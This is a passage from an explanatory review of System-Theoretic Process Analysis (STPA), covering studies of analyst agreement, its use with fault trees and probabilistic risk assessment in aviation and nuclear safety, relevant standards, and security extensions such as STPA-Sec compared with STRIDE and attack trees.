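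The validity result also depends on the reference analysis, which can have gaps. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' results with an analysis that two of the three researchers had developed. Experts reviewed the participants' false alarms and found that they might be credible risks. An analyst who identifies a risk missing from the reference therefore gets a lower score.

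### Thirty analysts and one fatal crash

The largest related test concerns CAST, the accident investigation method built on the same theory as STPA. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) compared CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet. AcciMap arranges contributing factors by system level and links them, while AcciNet attaches the factors to a network of tasks.

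Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian. They received training and practised each method on an earlier ferry disaster, then had an hour per method for the crash itself. Four weeks later they did it all again. The researchers made 360 comparisons. Of these, 90 compared a person's two attempts and 270 compared the second attempts of ten participants with at least five years' experience. The MCC scores were:

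| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

CAST had significantly better agreement between analysts than the other two methods, though still well short of the 0.8 that the researchers call strong. The significance is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treated the 90 comparisons for each method as separate observations. They come from only 45 pairs of the same ten people, with each pair counted in both directions.

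Analysts using CAST agreed with each other about as well as with their own earlier work. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from analysts being inconsistent rather than from lasting differences of opinion, although the ten people in the second column were not a random sample of the thirty. Analysts using AcciMap agreed with their own earlier work more than with each other, so individual habits seem to have mattered more.

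CAST's advantage may also come from the materials. Participants received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms and a list of 17 contributing factors. They only had to match each factor to a mechanism and classify the failure. For AcciMap, they received 37 factors and had to draw the links between them. Different analysts placed factors with similar consistency under both methods, with median hit rates of 0.61 for CAST and 0.57 for AcciMap. But the hit rate for AcciMap's links was only 0.27, and the CAST exercise had no equivalent task.

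These materials are also the main reason the test is only indirect evidence about STPA. An STPA team has to draw the control structure and think of the causes itself. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* acknowledges that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures. STPA analysts also have to imagine accidents that have not happened, while CAST analysts explain a known one. But only two of the thirty participants reported medium or high expertise in CAST, so specialists might agree more.

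An earlier study by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Overlap between analysts was 65% with CAST and 38% with AcciMap, but overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. For that accident, the choice of method seems to have affected the list of causes more than the choice of analyst did.

Validity was no better than reliability. In an earlier study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet against an expert analysis. They found moderate results for all three and judged them unsatisfactory.

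### Are FMEA and HAZOP more consistent?

The older methods have similar problems. In 2009, teams at two English hospitals in the same NHS trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams described the process in the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, about a third of each team's total. The teams also gave very different severity scores and risk priority numbers, so they would have fixed different problems first.

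The hospital teams agreed on the steps but disagreed about the failures. Two STPA teams with the same control structure could disagree in the same way. The hospital result can't be converted into an MCC because nobody can count the failures that both teams correctly left out. Researchers can calculate an MCC only when analysts choose from a fixed set of options, which makes the task easier than real hazard analysis.

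For HAZOP, Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, studied two chemical processes, each operated at several sites. They found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them. A simple model gives an idea of what this means. If each of n sites independently finds a hazard with probability p, the two outcomes are equally likely when

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = pⁿ

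This gives a p of about 63% for three sites and 60% for five. A typical HAZOP team would then miss more than a third of the hazards it could have found. These figures are rough, because the model assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Some of the differences may also have been justified, since Schmidt and Herbig point out that plants that are supposed to be identical rarely are identical.

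Schmidt and Herbig, who work for a process safety consultancy, conclude that HAZOP is not objective. They think its value comes from imposing discipline on a team and recording the team's judgements. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, see problems of reliability and validity in hazard analysis for cars, aviation and the process industry. Many methods have no published reliability or validity scores. Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, found that the reporting of reliability and validity in books about such methods had barely improved in more than 15 years.

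Weak agreement is therefore not a reason to prefer FMEA or HAZOP to STPA. The studies used different measures and tasks, so these figures also do not show that STPA is more consistent.

### Where analysts diverge

STPA analysts can begin to differ when they set the system boundary. At Warsaw, the tower's wind report to the crew did not match the tailwind. An analyst whose system includes only the aircraft would treat that report as an outside input. If the system also includes the tower, its staff become controllers in the model, and the analyst has to ask what they knew about the wind and why.

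The level of abstraction also varies. Leveson and Thomas encourage this by advising analysts to begin with broad commands, such as a climb manoeuvre, and later refine them into commands for pitch and thrust. One team may therefore have four table cells to fill in for the climb while another has eight. The difference should shrink as the first team adds detail, unless it runs out of time. A broad model can also hide a problem. If the flight crew is a single box, there is no arrow between the two pilots, so the analyst may not think to ask what happens if they misunderstand each other.

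Even with identical commands, analysts may choose different contexts. For the autobrake, one might consider a flooded runway and another a rejected takeoff.

In step four, analysts decide how far to pursue each cause. One may stop at missing touchdown feedback, while another continues to the hydroplaning tyres. Thomas's formal procedure allows a team to stop once it has a solution, so the depth depends partly on which solutions the team finds acceptable. Fault tree analysts make similar choices. MITRE's analysts, for example, stopped at the pilot's wrong response.

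Some of this variation is less serious than it would look from a score. Suppose one analyst writes that the autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, and another writes separate entries for dry, wet and flooded runways. These entries would not match under a strict comparison but would agree completely under a lenient one. Both analysts may also ask for the same design change. Comparing the final constraints would be more useful than comparing the wording of the UCAs, though it would miss differences in the reasons behind the constraints.

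### When one analyst's command is another's feedback

Leveson and Thomas think that mistaking feedback for control usually does little harm. Their view assumes that analysts will find in step four what they skipped in step three. Suppose the pilots declare an emergency too late. An analyst who drew the declaration as feedback should still find the problem in step four, when looking for reasons air traffic control might fail to clear a runway.

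This works only if the analyst has included the command to clear the runway, because otherwise there is no unsafe control action for the late declaration to explain. The classification may also affect the constraints. Treating the declaration as a command leads to a time limit for the crew, while treating it as feedback could require air traffic control to notice an aircraft in trouble when the crew says nothing. A safe system may need both constraints.

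In the CAST test, participants often classified such problems inconsistently. They sorted contributing factors into types of control or feedback failure, and the median hit rate between analysts was 0.56. The mean hit rate between a person's own two attempts was 0.43. If Leveson and Thomas are right, some of these differences would matter little by the end of a full analysis, but the test can't confirm this because participants stopped after the classification. The paper suggests that a simpler classification scheme would help.

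### Training, teams and review

All thirty participants in the CAST test had the same training, about six hours in total for the three methods, so the results do not show how much further training would help. The authors recommend repeating the study with a full day of training for each method and with highly trained analysts.

Thomas and Van Houdt provide some evidence that experienced engineers can learn to use STPA well. Specialists from NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities learned the method in workshops. They then applied it, alone and in groups, to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. They learned only afterwards about safety problems that had appeared in use. Thomas and Van Houdt report that participants found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked with existing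 methods. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether different participants found the same flaws.

Analysts who work in teams can still reach different results. The FMEA and HAZOP results came from teams, and three teams that used AcciMap on the same healthcare case identified 15, 21 and 31 causal links.

Combining separate analyses is more promising. In the Net-HARMS study, individuals did poorly, but Dallat and colleagues found that validity improved significantly when they pooled the results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling also adds false alarms. The earlier example can show both effects. Suppose every analyst has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent:

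| Analysts pooled | Hazards found, out of 20 | False alarms | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 19 | 22 | 0.54 |

The third analyst adds about two hazards and six false alarms, so the MCC falls slightly. The MCC weights misses and false alarms equally, but a reviewer might dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while a missed hazard could remain in the aircraft. A third analyst could therefore still be worthwhile. Keeping only the items that two analysts both found would remove nearly all the false alarms but leave only about 7 of the 20 hazards.

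## How is the method used where rules demand probabilities?

STPA produces constraints and loss scenarios, and neither comes with a likelihood. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant owners, however, have to give their regulators numbers. For large airliners in the United States, the targets are in FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that dates from August 2024. Engineers classify each failure condition by its effects, and the class determines the average probability they may accept per flight hour:

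| Class | Effects | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have one such event in a century. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure leads to a catastrophe.

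The invented figures in the earlier fault tree gave a loss of wheel braking on about 1.1 landings in a million, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour if flights last two hours. The FAA accepts a rate of up to three times the limit for a hazardous condition as "on the order of" that limit, but this rate would still be too high. An STPA of the same brakes produces no figure to compare with the limit.

The probability targets cover failures but not errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA notes that errors may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". For errors in complex systems, it accepts development assurance, a planned set of checks that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse. An aircraft maker therefore doesn't have to calculate the probability that someone wrote the wrong touchdown logic. The FAA also treats a calculated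 probability that meets the target as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. STPA could help with the parts of the assessment that have no numbers.

Nuclear regulators rely on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses fault trees and related models to estimate the risk of a whole plant. In Finland, an owner needs a PRA to build, operate or decommission a plant (Soukki and Julin, 2024, *Risk Informing Regulatory Oversight of Nuclear Facilities in Finland*). The Finnish guide YVL 2.8 set a design objective of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 100,000 per year.

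### The dispute over numbers

Leveson objects to fault tree probabilities because software and people do not fail at random and accidents can happen without any failure. Both objections also apply to PRA. Slides published by AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, cite two scientific evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, as evidence that PRA results are unreliable, and list new designs among the cases where PRA doesn't work. The aviation specialists in Thomas and Van Houdt's project had the same concern about technologies too new to have a reliable failure history.

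Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities on practical grounds. He writes that the frequency of an accident is often less interesting than the importance measures, which show how much each component or error contributes to the risk. Owners with limited budgets can use these measures to spend money where it reduces risk most. This matters especially for plants designed in the 1960s, because their owners can't redesign everything an analyst might object to.

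Importance measures can still rank events correctly despite some errors in the data. If every probability in a fault tree with single-event cut sets is ten times too low, the ranking stays the same. But the measures are unreliable when a scenario is missing. In the brake example, adding the flooded runway made everything else in the tree look minor. Leveson's criticism is therefore strongest when analysts leave out whatever they can't quantify.

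Regulators also need a common scale for comparing risk, because two aircraft could have identical lists of loss scenarios even if one was a thousand times more likely to crash. Leaving out probabilities still implies an assumption about likelihood. A fault tree that omits software errors gives them a probability of zero, while an STPA team treats every scenario as possible. The team's assumption is safer, but it gives an owner little help in deciding what to fix first.

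### Ranking the results

*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that an STPA can produce hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and scenarios. The method has no built-in way to rank them.

The simplest way to rank unsafe control actions (UCAs) is by the severity of the losses they can lead to. Stakeholders need only agree on which losses are worst, but this ranking often produces ties. In the handbook's example, all four aircraft hazards can lead to loss of life, so all six of the autobrake's UCAs would rank equally.

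Berger describes a finer ranking that adapts the risk priority number from FMEA. Analysts first score each UCA, then each scenario that could cause it:

RPN(UCA) = severity × time to respond × knowledge of the UCA

RPN(scenario) = RPN(UCA) × likelihood × knowledge of the scenario

Each score runs from 1 to 5. A high score for time means there is little time, and a high score for knowledge means the analysts know little. A UCA can therefore score up to 125 and a scenario up to 3,125. The team drops the lowest-scoring UCAs before step four, so it doesn't have to look for their causes.

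This approach has the usual problem of multiplying ordinal scores. It also assumes that analysts can judge a UCA before they know what might cause it, and that they know the limits of their own knowledge. At Moerdijk, the temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the explosion, so a UCA for heating the reactor too quickly would deserve a 5 for both severity and time. But the designers and operators were sure that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. A team that shared their confidence would score knowledge as 1 instead of 5, which would give the UCA a total of 25 instead of the maximum 125, and the team might drop it.

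Berger recommends involving system experts closely in these decisions. She found that the ranking shifted work towards estimating scores without reducing the total amount of work. She thinks the benefit comes later, when engineers use the results to change the design.

### Backup cooling at Loviisa

Koivisto compared STPA with an existing PRA at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. His paper is based on a master's thesis funded by Fortum, the plant's owner. He studied the backup cooling for the spent fuel pool. If the normal cooling fails, the water eventually boils, and the backup system pumps in more to replace what evaporates. It can draw on an emergency tank, a sump or an outside source such as a fire engine's pump. The system has no automatic control, and staff start the pump by hand.

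The PRA deals with melting fuel, so Koivisto made that his only loss. He listed two hazards: the water boils down to the top of the fuel, or something clogs a cooling channel. He drew the control structure from plant documents, operating procedures and expert judgement, then compared his scenarios with the events in the plant's fault tree:

| Source of events in the existing model | Events | Found with STPA |
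|---|---|---|
| FMEA of 27 components | 40 failure modes | All 40 |
| Human reliability analysis | 4 operator errors | Similar scenarios for all 4, with more detail |

The existing model uses a single probability that the operator doesn't recognise the need for the backup system or fails to operate it. The STPA scenarios describe how operation could fail. Flooding or radiation might keep the field operator away from the valves, or the operator might follow the wrong procedure and connect the emergency tank when it is already empty. In another scenario, the operator makes the right connection, but there is air in the feed line. During a severe accident nobody can reach the valve that would release the air, so it destroys the pump.

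Such details could improve the probability estimates in Loviisa's PRA, where human error is a major source of uncertainty. But they are hard to fit into the model, because the plant's analysts deliberately keep its treatment of human error simple enough to maintain. The number of scenarios can't replace a probability either, because it depends on how readily the analyst combines similar causes. Koivisto could recover the component failures only by writing scenarios around single devices. The handbook warns that this reduces STPA to an FMEA, and he thinks an FMEA is probably the more effective way to find such failures.

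He concluded that STPA was promising but that its benefits for the PRA were "not enough to justify its use". The experts he consulted found the control diagram the most useful part, because it combined information from many documents in one picture.

The study is better evidence of what STPA can cover than of what it can add to an existing model. Koivisto doesn't report keeping his analysis separate from the existing model, so he may have known what to look for. The case also gave STPA less opportunity to add anything, because the system was small and had no automation, and engineers had been improving the plant's PRA since the 1980s. He expects STPA to become more useful as nuclear control systems depend more on software.

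### Combining STPA with fault trees

Engineers can use STPA to find scenarios and fault trees to quantify the ones for which they have data. For the wheel brakes, the scenarios might divide like this:

| Scenario | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The BSCU loses power during the landing roll | Failure rates, in a fault tree |
| Hydroplaning hides the landing | Weather and runway records, in a fault tree |
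| A busy processor delays the Brake command | Timing tests at maximum load |
| The BSCU takes a brief zero wheel speed for a stop | A change to the logic, then review and testing |

Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) combined functional hazard assessment, fault trees and STPA in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, which analyzes a real design at India's National Aerospace Laboratories. The system shakes the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall and, if the pilot doesn't respond, pushes the column forward to lower the nose. They first used functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could fail and how bad the effects would be, and found eight failure conditions. Fault trees for the worst conditions gave 12 minimal cut sets. STPA gave 31 UCAs, nine of which were absent from the other analyses.

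Some of the resulting constraints contain numbers that engineers can check. For example, they can use a fault tree to check whether the signal path to the actuators is available at least 99.999% of the time, as required, and test whether the control surfaces move within the required 50 milliseconds of a command.

Nanda and colleagues advise starting with STPA in one passage, but their four-step workflow puts it third, after the fault trees. In the last step, the team links each UCA to an existing failure condition and cut set. The nine new UCAs have nothing to link to, so the team would have to extend the trees. Until then, the workflow can't quantify those nine, despite the claim that it quantifies every hazard. Starting with STPA would avoid this problem.

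Combining the methods doesn't correct the mistakes made in each one. Three of the 31 UCAs repeat the command, type and hazard of three others, and only two are of the "provided" type. None of the 31 describes the system pushing the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall. Software did this before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, because of a faulty sensor reading.

The sample cut set has a similar weakness. It uses AND to join the failures of an angle-of-attack sensor (rate 10⁻⁴) and the actuator (3.45 × 10⁻⁷), which gives about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the system needs both parts to work, either failure alone would disable it, and the correct figure would be about 10⁻⁴. The AND is right only if the design has backups that Nanda and colleagues don't describe.

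### HAZCADS in nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry has a more developed combination, called HAZCADS. Sandia National Laboratories created it in research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), after EPRI had concluded that no single method could handle digital control systems. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe how it works:

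1. The analysts draw a control structure and identify the UCAs, as in an ordinary STPA.
2. They build an ordinary fault tree for the same system.
3. They insert the UCAs into the tree as "undeveloped events", whose causes they have yet to trace.
4. They solve the tree and sort the cut sets by the kinds of event they contain.

Williams and Clark demonstrated this on an invented but typical system that feeds water to two steam generators. The event they analysed was the loss of both:

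| Contents of the cut set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 14% |
| Hardware failures and UCAs | 120 | 47% |
| UCAs only | 100 | 39% |

The ordinary fault tree had found only the 36 cut sets in the top row. The 100 in the bottom row need no hardware failure. Eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so engineers could concentrate on the other ten. This result applies only to the loss of feedwater. Any of the eight might still overcool the reactor, and overcooling would need its own fault tree.

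In *HAZCADS*, Clark and Williams (2019) rank the UCAs without calculating probabilities for the enlarged tree. They set each UCA to true and then false and measure how much the result changes. This avoids guessing how often software will go wrong, but it assumes the tree's gates are right. They also note that STPA's fourth step can greatly expand the work, and that EPRI moved that step to separate methods.

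Clark and Williams report, on a slide titled "Sales Pitch", that HAZCADS had always uncovered the root cause in exercises on real plant systems with known problems. They don't say how many exercises there were or whether the analysts knew about the problems beforehand.

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimate the probability of software failures with a method called BAHAMAS. It uses a Bayesian belief network, a model of how the probabilities of related events depend on one another, and accounts for the work done over the software's life. They acknowledge that the method needs more work on verification and uncertainty. Its estimates could fill a gap in a PRA, but a programmer would still need a scenario to know what to fix.

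### What the standards ask for

None of the SAE standards requires a company to use STPA. The main safety guideline for civil aircraft is ARP4761A, which SAE issued in December 2023 to replace ARP 4761. Its methods include functional hazard assessment, fault trees and FMEA. The FAA accepts the guideline's methods when engineers apply them correctly, but it also allows others.

A proposed companion document, AIR6913, would explain how to use STPA alongside ARP4761A. Its draft calls STPA a "supplemental lens", so it would permit STPA as an addition but not as a replacement. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reports that the draft failed its ballot, with 48 of 80 votes in favour when it needed 60. All 32 opponents proposed wording they could accept, and the committee planned to vote again. SAE had not issued the document as of March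 2025.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) also offers guidance for safety experts who choose to use STPA.

For cars, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022), also known as J3187, describes how STPA "may be applied" in a safety assessment by those who want to use it. ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has failed, for example because a sensor cannot cope with the conditions. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists STPA as a way to assess cars under an earlier version, ISO/PAS 21448, so the method is accepted there but not compulsory.

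SAE International's J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (March 2025), is stricter about the method and specifies what a team must do for its work to count as an STPA. But it leaves the decision to use STPA to others, stating only that the standard "may be used" to meet contractual or regulatory requirements. One of its examples is a defence contract that makes STPA mandatory, so a customer can require the method even when no regulator does.

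MIT also lists IEC 63187, a safety framework for the defence industry, and two EPRI reports on STPA for digital controls in nuclear plants. The EPRI reports are industry guidance and don't remove a regulator's requirement for a PRA. According to Koivisto, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed STPA and sees its main value in finding previously unrecognised risks.

### Reports from organisations that use it

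By the time of Thomas and Van Houdt's report, the FAA had covered STPA in its internal certification training for six years, and the European aviation authority had used it in projects and rule-making. The report also cites conference talks about STPA at Embraer and STAMP at FedEx's air operations. These talks show that companies have tried the approach, but not how much they gained from it.

Even so, the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit a safety case based on STPA, and no specific criteria for its staff to use in reviewing one. The specialists in the project also said a company that finds new weaknesses with STPA has little reason to tell a regulator, because doing so could delay certification and bring more scrutiny. Public accounts may therefore leave out some of the method's most important findings.

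The specialists' recommendations ranged from pilot programmes to making STPA results mandatory. Most of the specialists believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. They were judging with hindsight, and one of the report's two authors, Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The report is not FAA policy.

Other users describe more modest benefits. Nanda and colleagues report that keeping all their analyses in one software model cut the time spent matching hazards to requirements by 30%, though this benefit came from the software and not specifically from STPA. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner (2024) tried the method on a test programme for a remotely piloted aircraft. According to Nanda and colleagues, STPA helped test engineers and system experts work together and exposed gaps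 in the test plans, but it was hard to learn. The team also had trouble connecting STPA's results to specific hardware and software failures, information that a fault tree needs.

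## Can the same analysis cover deliberate attack?

In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles that attackers could have hijacked remotely (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*). Engineers can't estimate the chance of a deliberate attack from failure records, because an attacker chooses the time and the target. STPA doesn't use probabilities, and its developers think it can cover attacks with one addition to step four.

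### Why the first three steps stay the same

In UCA-1, the autobrake does not brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed. The aircraft may then overrun the runway, whether water or an attacker caused the false input to the BSCU. The hazard, the unsafe control action and constraint C-1 are therefore the same in both cases.

The lists may still grow. If stakeholders care about stolen flight data, for example, the analysts need to add a loss for it, and probably a hazard and some new commands, but they write each entry the same way.

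A study of a ship's ballast system, which pumps water in and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced, shows why causes should stay out of step three. In *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) list 17 UCAs for the command that starts the pump. In three of them, the engine controller gives the command after being compromised by a person, a component failure or a hacker. Three more list the same causes for the controller failing to give the command. By the handbook's rules, 12 of the 17 are causes and belong in step four. The other five describe a command that has wrong values, isn't needed, lasts too long, ends too soon or comes at the wrong time. A designer can write constraints for those five without knowing who or what might cause them.

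### What step four adds

In step four, Leveson and Thomas have analysts ask whether an adversary could forge, alter, block, delay or read each command and each piece of feedback. Analysts also ask whether an adversary could plant a flaw in the control algorithm or interfere with the controlled process, for example by switching the brakes to the alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU.

Two of the earlier wheel-brake scenarios have close counterparts:

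| | False speed signal | Blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The aircraft lands, but a forged signal shows wheels that are barely turning. The BSCU treats the aircraft as airborne and does not brake. | The BSCU sends the Brake command, but an adversary stops it from reaching the brakes. |
| Accident with the same effect | Hydroplaning tyres | A wiring error |
| Existing requirement that helps | Detect touchdown in a set time on a flooded runway | Compare brake pressure with the command and warn the crew |
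| How an attacker could defeat it | By also forging the other signs of a landing | By also altering the pressure reading |

The last row matters most, because many safety requirements rely on a second signal to catch an error in the first. This works when the errors are independent, but if an attacker has entered a network that carries both signals, forging the second may be no harder than forging the first. The analysts have to find out which signals share a network, a supplier or a maintenance computer, and a control structure normally shows none of these.

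Analysts may not think of attacks unless the method prompts them. The ordinary STPA of the car's collision avoidance system, for example, missed the attacker that the FMEA listed.

### STPA-Sec and its successors

The security version of the method is called STPA-Sec. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed moving the focus from threats to the system structure that lets them cause losses. Threats are numerous and changing, and defenders know little about many of them, whereas the system's owners can write a short list of unacceptable losses themselves. A team that starts from threats may also build strong defences against the wrong attacker.

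One constraint proposed for the ballast system works against many threats. Sahay and colleagues recommend limiting how far any command can raise or lower the water, which protects the ship from both a hacked bridge computer and a pump that runs too long by accident.

Starting from losses also helps with attacks that look like normal operation. According to *Identifying safety-critical attacks targeting cyber-physical systems*, a thesis from Imperial College London, only some attacks affect safety, and sophisticated attacks often use apparently legitimate commands. If an attacker sends a Brake command from a valid account, checking the sender would not stop it, but a constraint against braking during a normal takeoff could, as long as the attacker doesn't control whatever enforces the constraint.

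Several researchers have since modified STPA-Sec. Berger lists a version for privacy, several combinations with older security methods, and STPA-SafeSec. Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) developed STPA-SafeSec for systems such as power grids and water networks. They consider HAZOP poorly suited to assessing such systems.

For beginners, Berger recommends another successor, called the STPA-Extension, because it changes the basic steps least. It has three main additions:

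- In step three, analysts also look for commands with too high or too low a value, and for commands that the receiver does not follow.
- In step four, they test each UCA against four causes: wrong or missing inputs, a flawed control algorithm, a wrong process model or feedback, and a command that the equipment carries out badly.
- They then examine every component involved and sort the underlying causes into accidental and intentional.

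The additions to step three mostly rearrange existing work, since Leveson and Thomas already put wrong values under "provided" and leave commands that nobody follows to step four. Sorting the causes is more useful, because a designer can see hydroplaning and a forged signal together and look for a solution that handles both. But going through every component resembles an FMEA and adds to an already long analysis. Berger's guide describes the procedure but doesn't report how many extra problems the procedure finds.

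### Attack trees and STRIDE

Security engineers have their own methods, such as the attack tree. It has the structure of a fault tree, but its top event is an attacker's goal and its branches are ways to achieve it. If the BSCU checks wheel speed against the inertial reference unit, an attacker must forge both signals, so an AND gate joins those two steps. Analysts can add the cost or skill that each step needs.

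STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed in 1999. Its letters stand for six threats:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else
- tampering with data or equipment
- repudiation, or denying an action afterwards
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that the attacker should not have

Analysts draw a diagram of the system's components and the data that flows between them, then apply the list to each component or connection. Most of the list overlaps with the security question in step four. Repudiation does not, although false records could mislead accident investigators.

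| | STPA-Sec | STRIDE | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Losses | Components and data flows | One goal of an attacker |
| Attacker | Anyone able to interfere with the control loop | Six kinds of threat | Someone who needs certain steps to reach the goal |
| Level of detail | Commands and feedback | Each component or connection | As deep as the analyst goes |
| Physical harm | Included from the start | Only if analysts add it | Included if it is the chosen goal |

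*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes traditional security methods as bottom-up, in contrast to STPA-Sec. The label doesn't fit every method well. An attack tree works down from a goal, and Sahay and colleagues describe STRIDE as top-down too. A clearer difference is whether analysts consider the physical process. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, found that most threat models concentrate on IT systems even when the subject is cyber-physical. It suggests bringing in specialists who know the physical equipment.

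Few studies compare the methods with numbers. Torkildson and colleagues had already applied STPA and STPA-Sec to the ReVolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. They then added five other methods, one at a time, and counted the new threats:

| Method added to STPA-Sec | New threats |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function | 2 |
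| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Model of social and technical dependencies | 0 |

Most of the threats found with the data flow diagram involved missing encryption between components. The researchers had listed loss of information as a loss, but they did not find these threats through the control loops, because encryption seemed to have little to do with steering the boat. Listing a loss is therefore not enough if the model leaves out the paths that lead to it.

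The counts are small and come from one boat. The same researchers did all the analyses, so they may have found some of the new threats because they looked again. The misuse cases also pointed to data flows and encryption, so the results may overlap. Torkildson and colleagues don't report how many threats STPA-Sec found that the other methods would have missed.

They also concluded that doing the security analysis first reveals more safety risks. Their evidence is a list of four kinds of communication that need encryption, such as messages from the remote controller. An attack on any of the four might cause a UCA, but they don't show that analyzing security first produced any additional UCAs.

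In their ship study, Sahay and colleagues used STRIDE to list six threats for each of three components, and they rated 7 of the 18 threats as high risk. None of the seven concerns the ballast tank's computer, because other systems shield it from the internet. That rating could change if a technician connected the computer to the internet by mistake. The counts of 18 threats and 17 UCAs don't show which method is better, because the two lists describe different things. Sahay and colleagues recommend using STRIDE's threats as input to STPA-Sec.

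Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu (2025), in *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS*, present an automated framework that combines STPA-Sec and STRIDE to identify attacks that can compromise safety. It also generates parts of an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe.

### When safety and security conflict

A security device in rental cars once brought car ferries in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had installed it to stop thieves from towing the cars, and it disabled any car that moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and tow trucks had to pull the cars ashore. The security constraint was reasonable on a street, but nobody had considered the context of a moving ferry.

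Some conflicts remain even when analysts consider every context. Suppose the control room of a chemical plant has one door with an electronic lock. There are two hazards: people cannot get through the door in a fire, and an intruder can reach the controls. For the command "unlock the door", Thomas's context table would be:

| Fire | Intruder outside | Hazard if given? | Hazard if withheld? | Requirement |
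|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | None from safety or security |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Must stay locked |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Must unlock |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict |

An intruder can start a fire, so the two events in the last row are not necessarily independent. If they were, with a fire on one day in 10,000 and an intruder on one in 1,000, they would coincide about once in 27,000 years, and a safety engineer might dismiss the row as a coincidence. The intruder may need only a false alarm, because the lock responds to the alarm and cannot detect the fire itself. The true context is then the second row, while the lock's process model matches the fourth.

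The conflict exists partly because one command controls both leaving and entering. The designers could keep the door locked from the outside and fit a mechanical handle that always opens it from the inside. People could then escape without the system first verifying that the fire is real. Rescuers would still need a way in, such as a key held by the fire service. The analysts would have to consider that the key could be stolen and that an intruder could slip in as the staff run out.

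The brakes have a similar conflict. Suppose the BSCU accepts a wheel speed message only after checking that it came from the real sensor. If the check takes 50 milliseconds, an aircraft at 70 metres per second travels another 3.5 metres, which is easy to allow for. Deciding what the BSCU should do when a message fails the check is harder. The check gives no protection if the BSCU accepts the message anyway, but if it ignores the message, an expired security key could make it reject correct signals and withhold braking. The designers might have the BSCU warn the crew and give them manual braking that doesn't depend on those messages.

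### Objections and replies

An attacker can study a system and look for whatever the analysts left out. Suppose an analysis covers 95% of the ways to disable the brakes. If accidents were spread evenly across all of them, the analysis would cover 95% of accidents. But an attacker who finds one of the remaining ways can use it every time.

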